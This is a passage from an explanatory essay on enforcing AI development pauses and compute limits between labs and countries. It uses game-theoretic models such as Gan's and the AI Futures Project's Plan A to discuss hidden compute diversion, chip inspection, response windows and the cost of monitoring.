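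A lab that broke the rule would not have to hide much compute. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so the first chips add the most speed. By the model's arrival formula, a lab that secretly raised its capability share from 0.06% to 1% of compute would finish about 23 months early, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33% to about 74%. Customers would receive about 95% of compute under this rule, so a lab could disguise the extra research as ordinary business.

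A looser rule would be easier to enforce. If the common share were 7.7%, which delays the labs by 12 months, the same amount of hidden compute would gain a lab less than a month and raise its chance only to about 35%. If everyone complies, the stricter rule lowers the risk to 6% and the looser one only to 47%. But a government that could not detect small diversions might do better with the looser rule.

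Inspectors would need to know how many chips each developer has and what the chips are used for. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Both countries also make their research transparent, because a better training method can speed up progress without additional chips.

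An inspector who detects a lab's violation early can stop its training until the others catch up, which removes the lab's head start and much of the need for a fine. Detection speed also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where restraint can fail if a lab's progress stays hidden for too long.

### A pause that becomes harder to police

The longer a pause lasts, the less time there may be to respond if a country secretly breaks it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries agree to stop advancing capability while their compute keeps doubling every six months. The capability gap between them stays the same, but a follower that secretly restarted research would have more and more chips. It would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it restarted after two years.

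This catch-up time, less any delay in reacting, is the response window. When the window is shorter, inspectors have to find cheating sooner, so deterring it takes more monitoring. A country will pay for monitoring only up to the amount it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, the cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.89 months. After that, voluntary cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, even though neither country has cheated and the follower is no closer to the leader.

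| Version of the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do extra safety research and can verify each other's | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

None of these versions would last long enough for Plan A's five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. Countries could improve on them by combining cheaper monitoring with matched safety research or by responding faster. Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting.

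The dates are uncertain because Gan assumes values for each country's gain from cooperating and for the cost of monitoring, and assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that period shrinks too, cooperation could end sooner. The cost of monitoring includes only money and staff, but a government may worry more about foreign inspectors learning its secrets. As in the pacing model, it is still an equilibrium for both sides to race, even while cooperation is possible.

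More evenly matched countries have less time. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two are equally capable, an agreement can hold only if a cheater would need a lead at least as long as the critical window to gain a decisive advantage.

American labs are close to equal, as OpenAI showed by matching Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills within weeks, so a domestic speed limit might leave inspectors very little time. But a national regulator can have powers that one country lacks over another. If the law allowed, it could place staff permanently in data centres and order a lab to stop the same day.

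The window in Gan's example shrinks because the follower's compute keeps growing. If both countries also stopped adding chips, catching up would take the follower as long in the fifth year as in the first, unless it found better methods. Such an agreement would have to cover data centres as well as research, and it would conflict with labs' existing commitments to buy compute.
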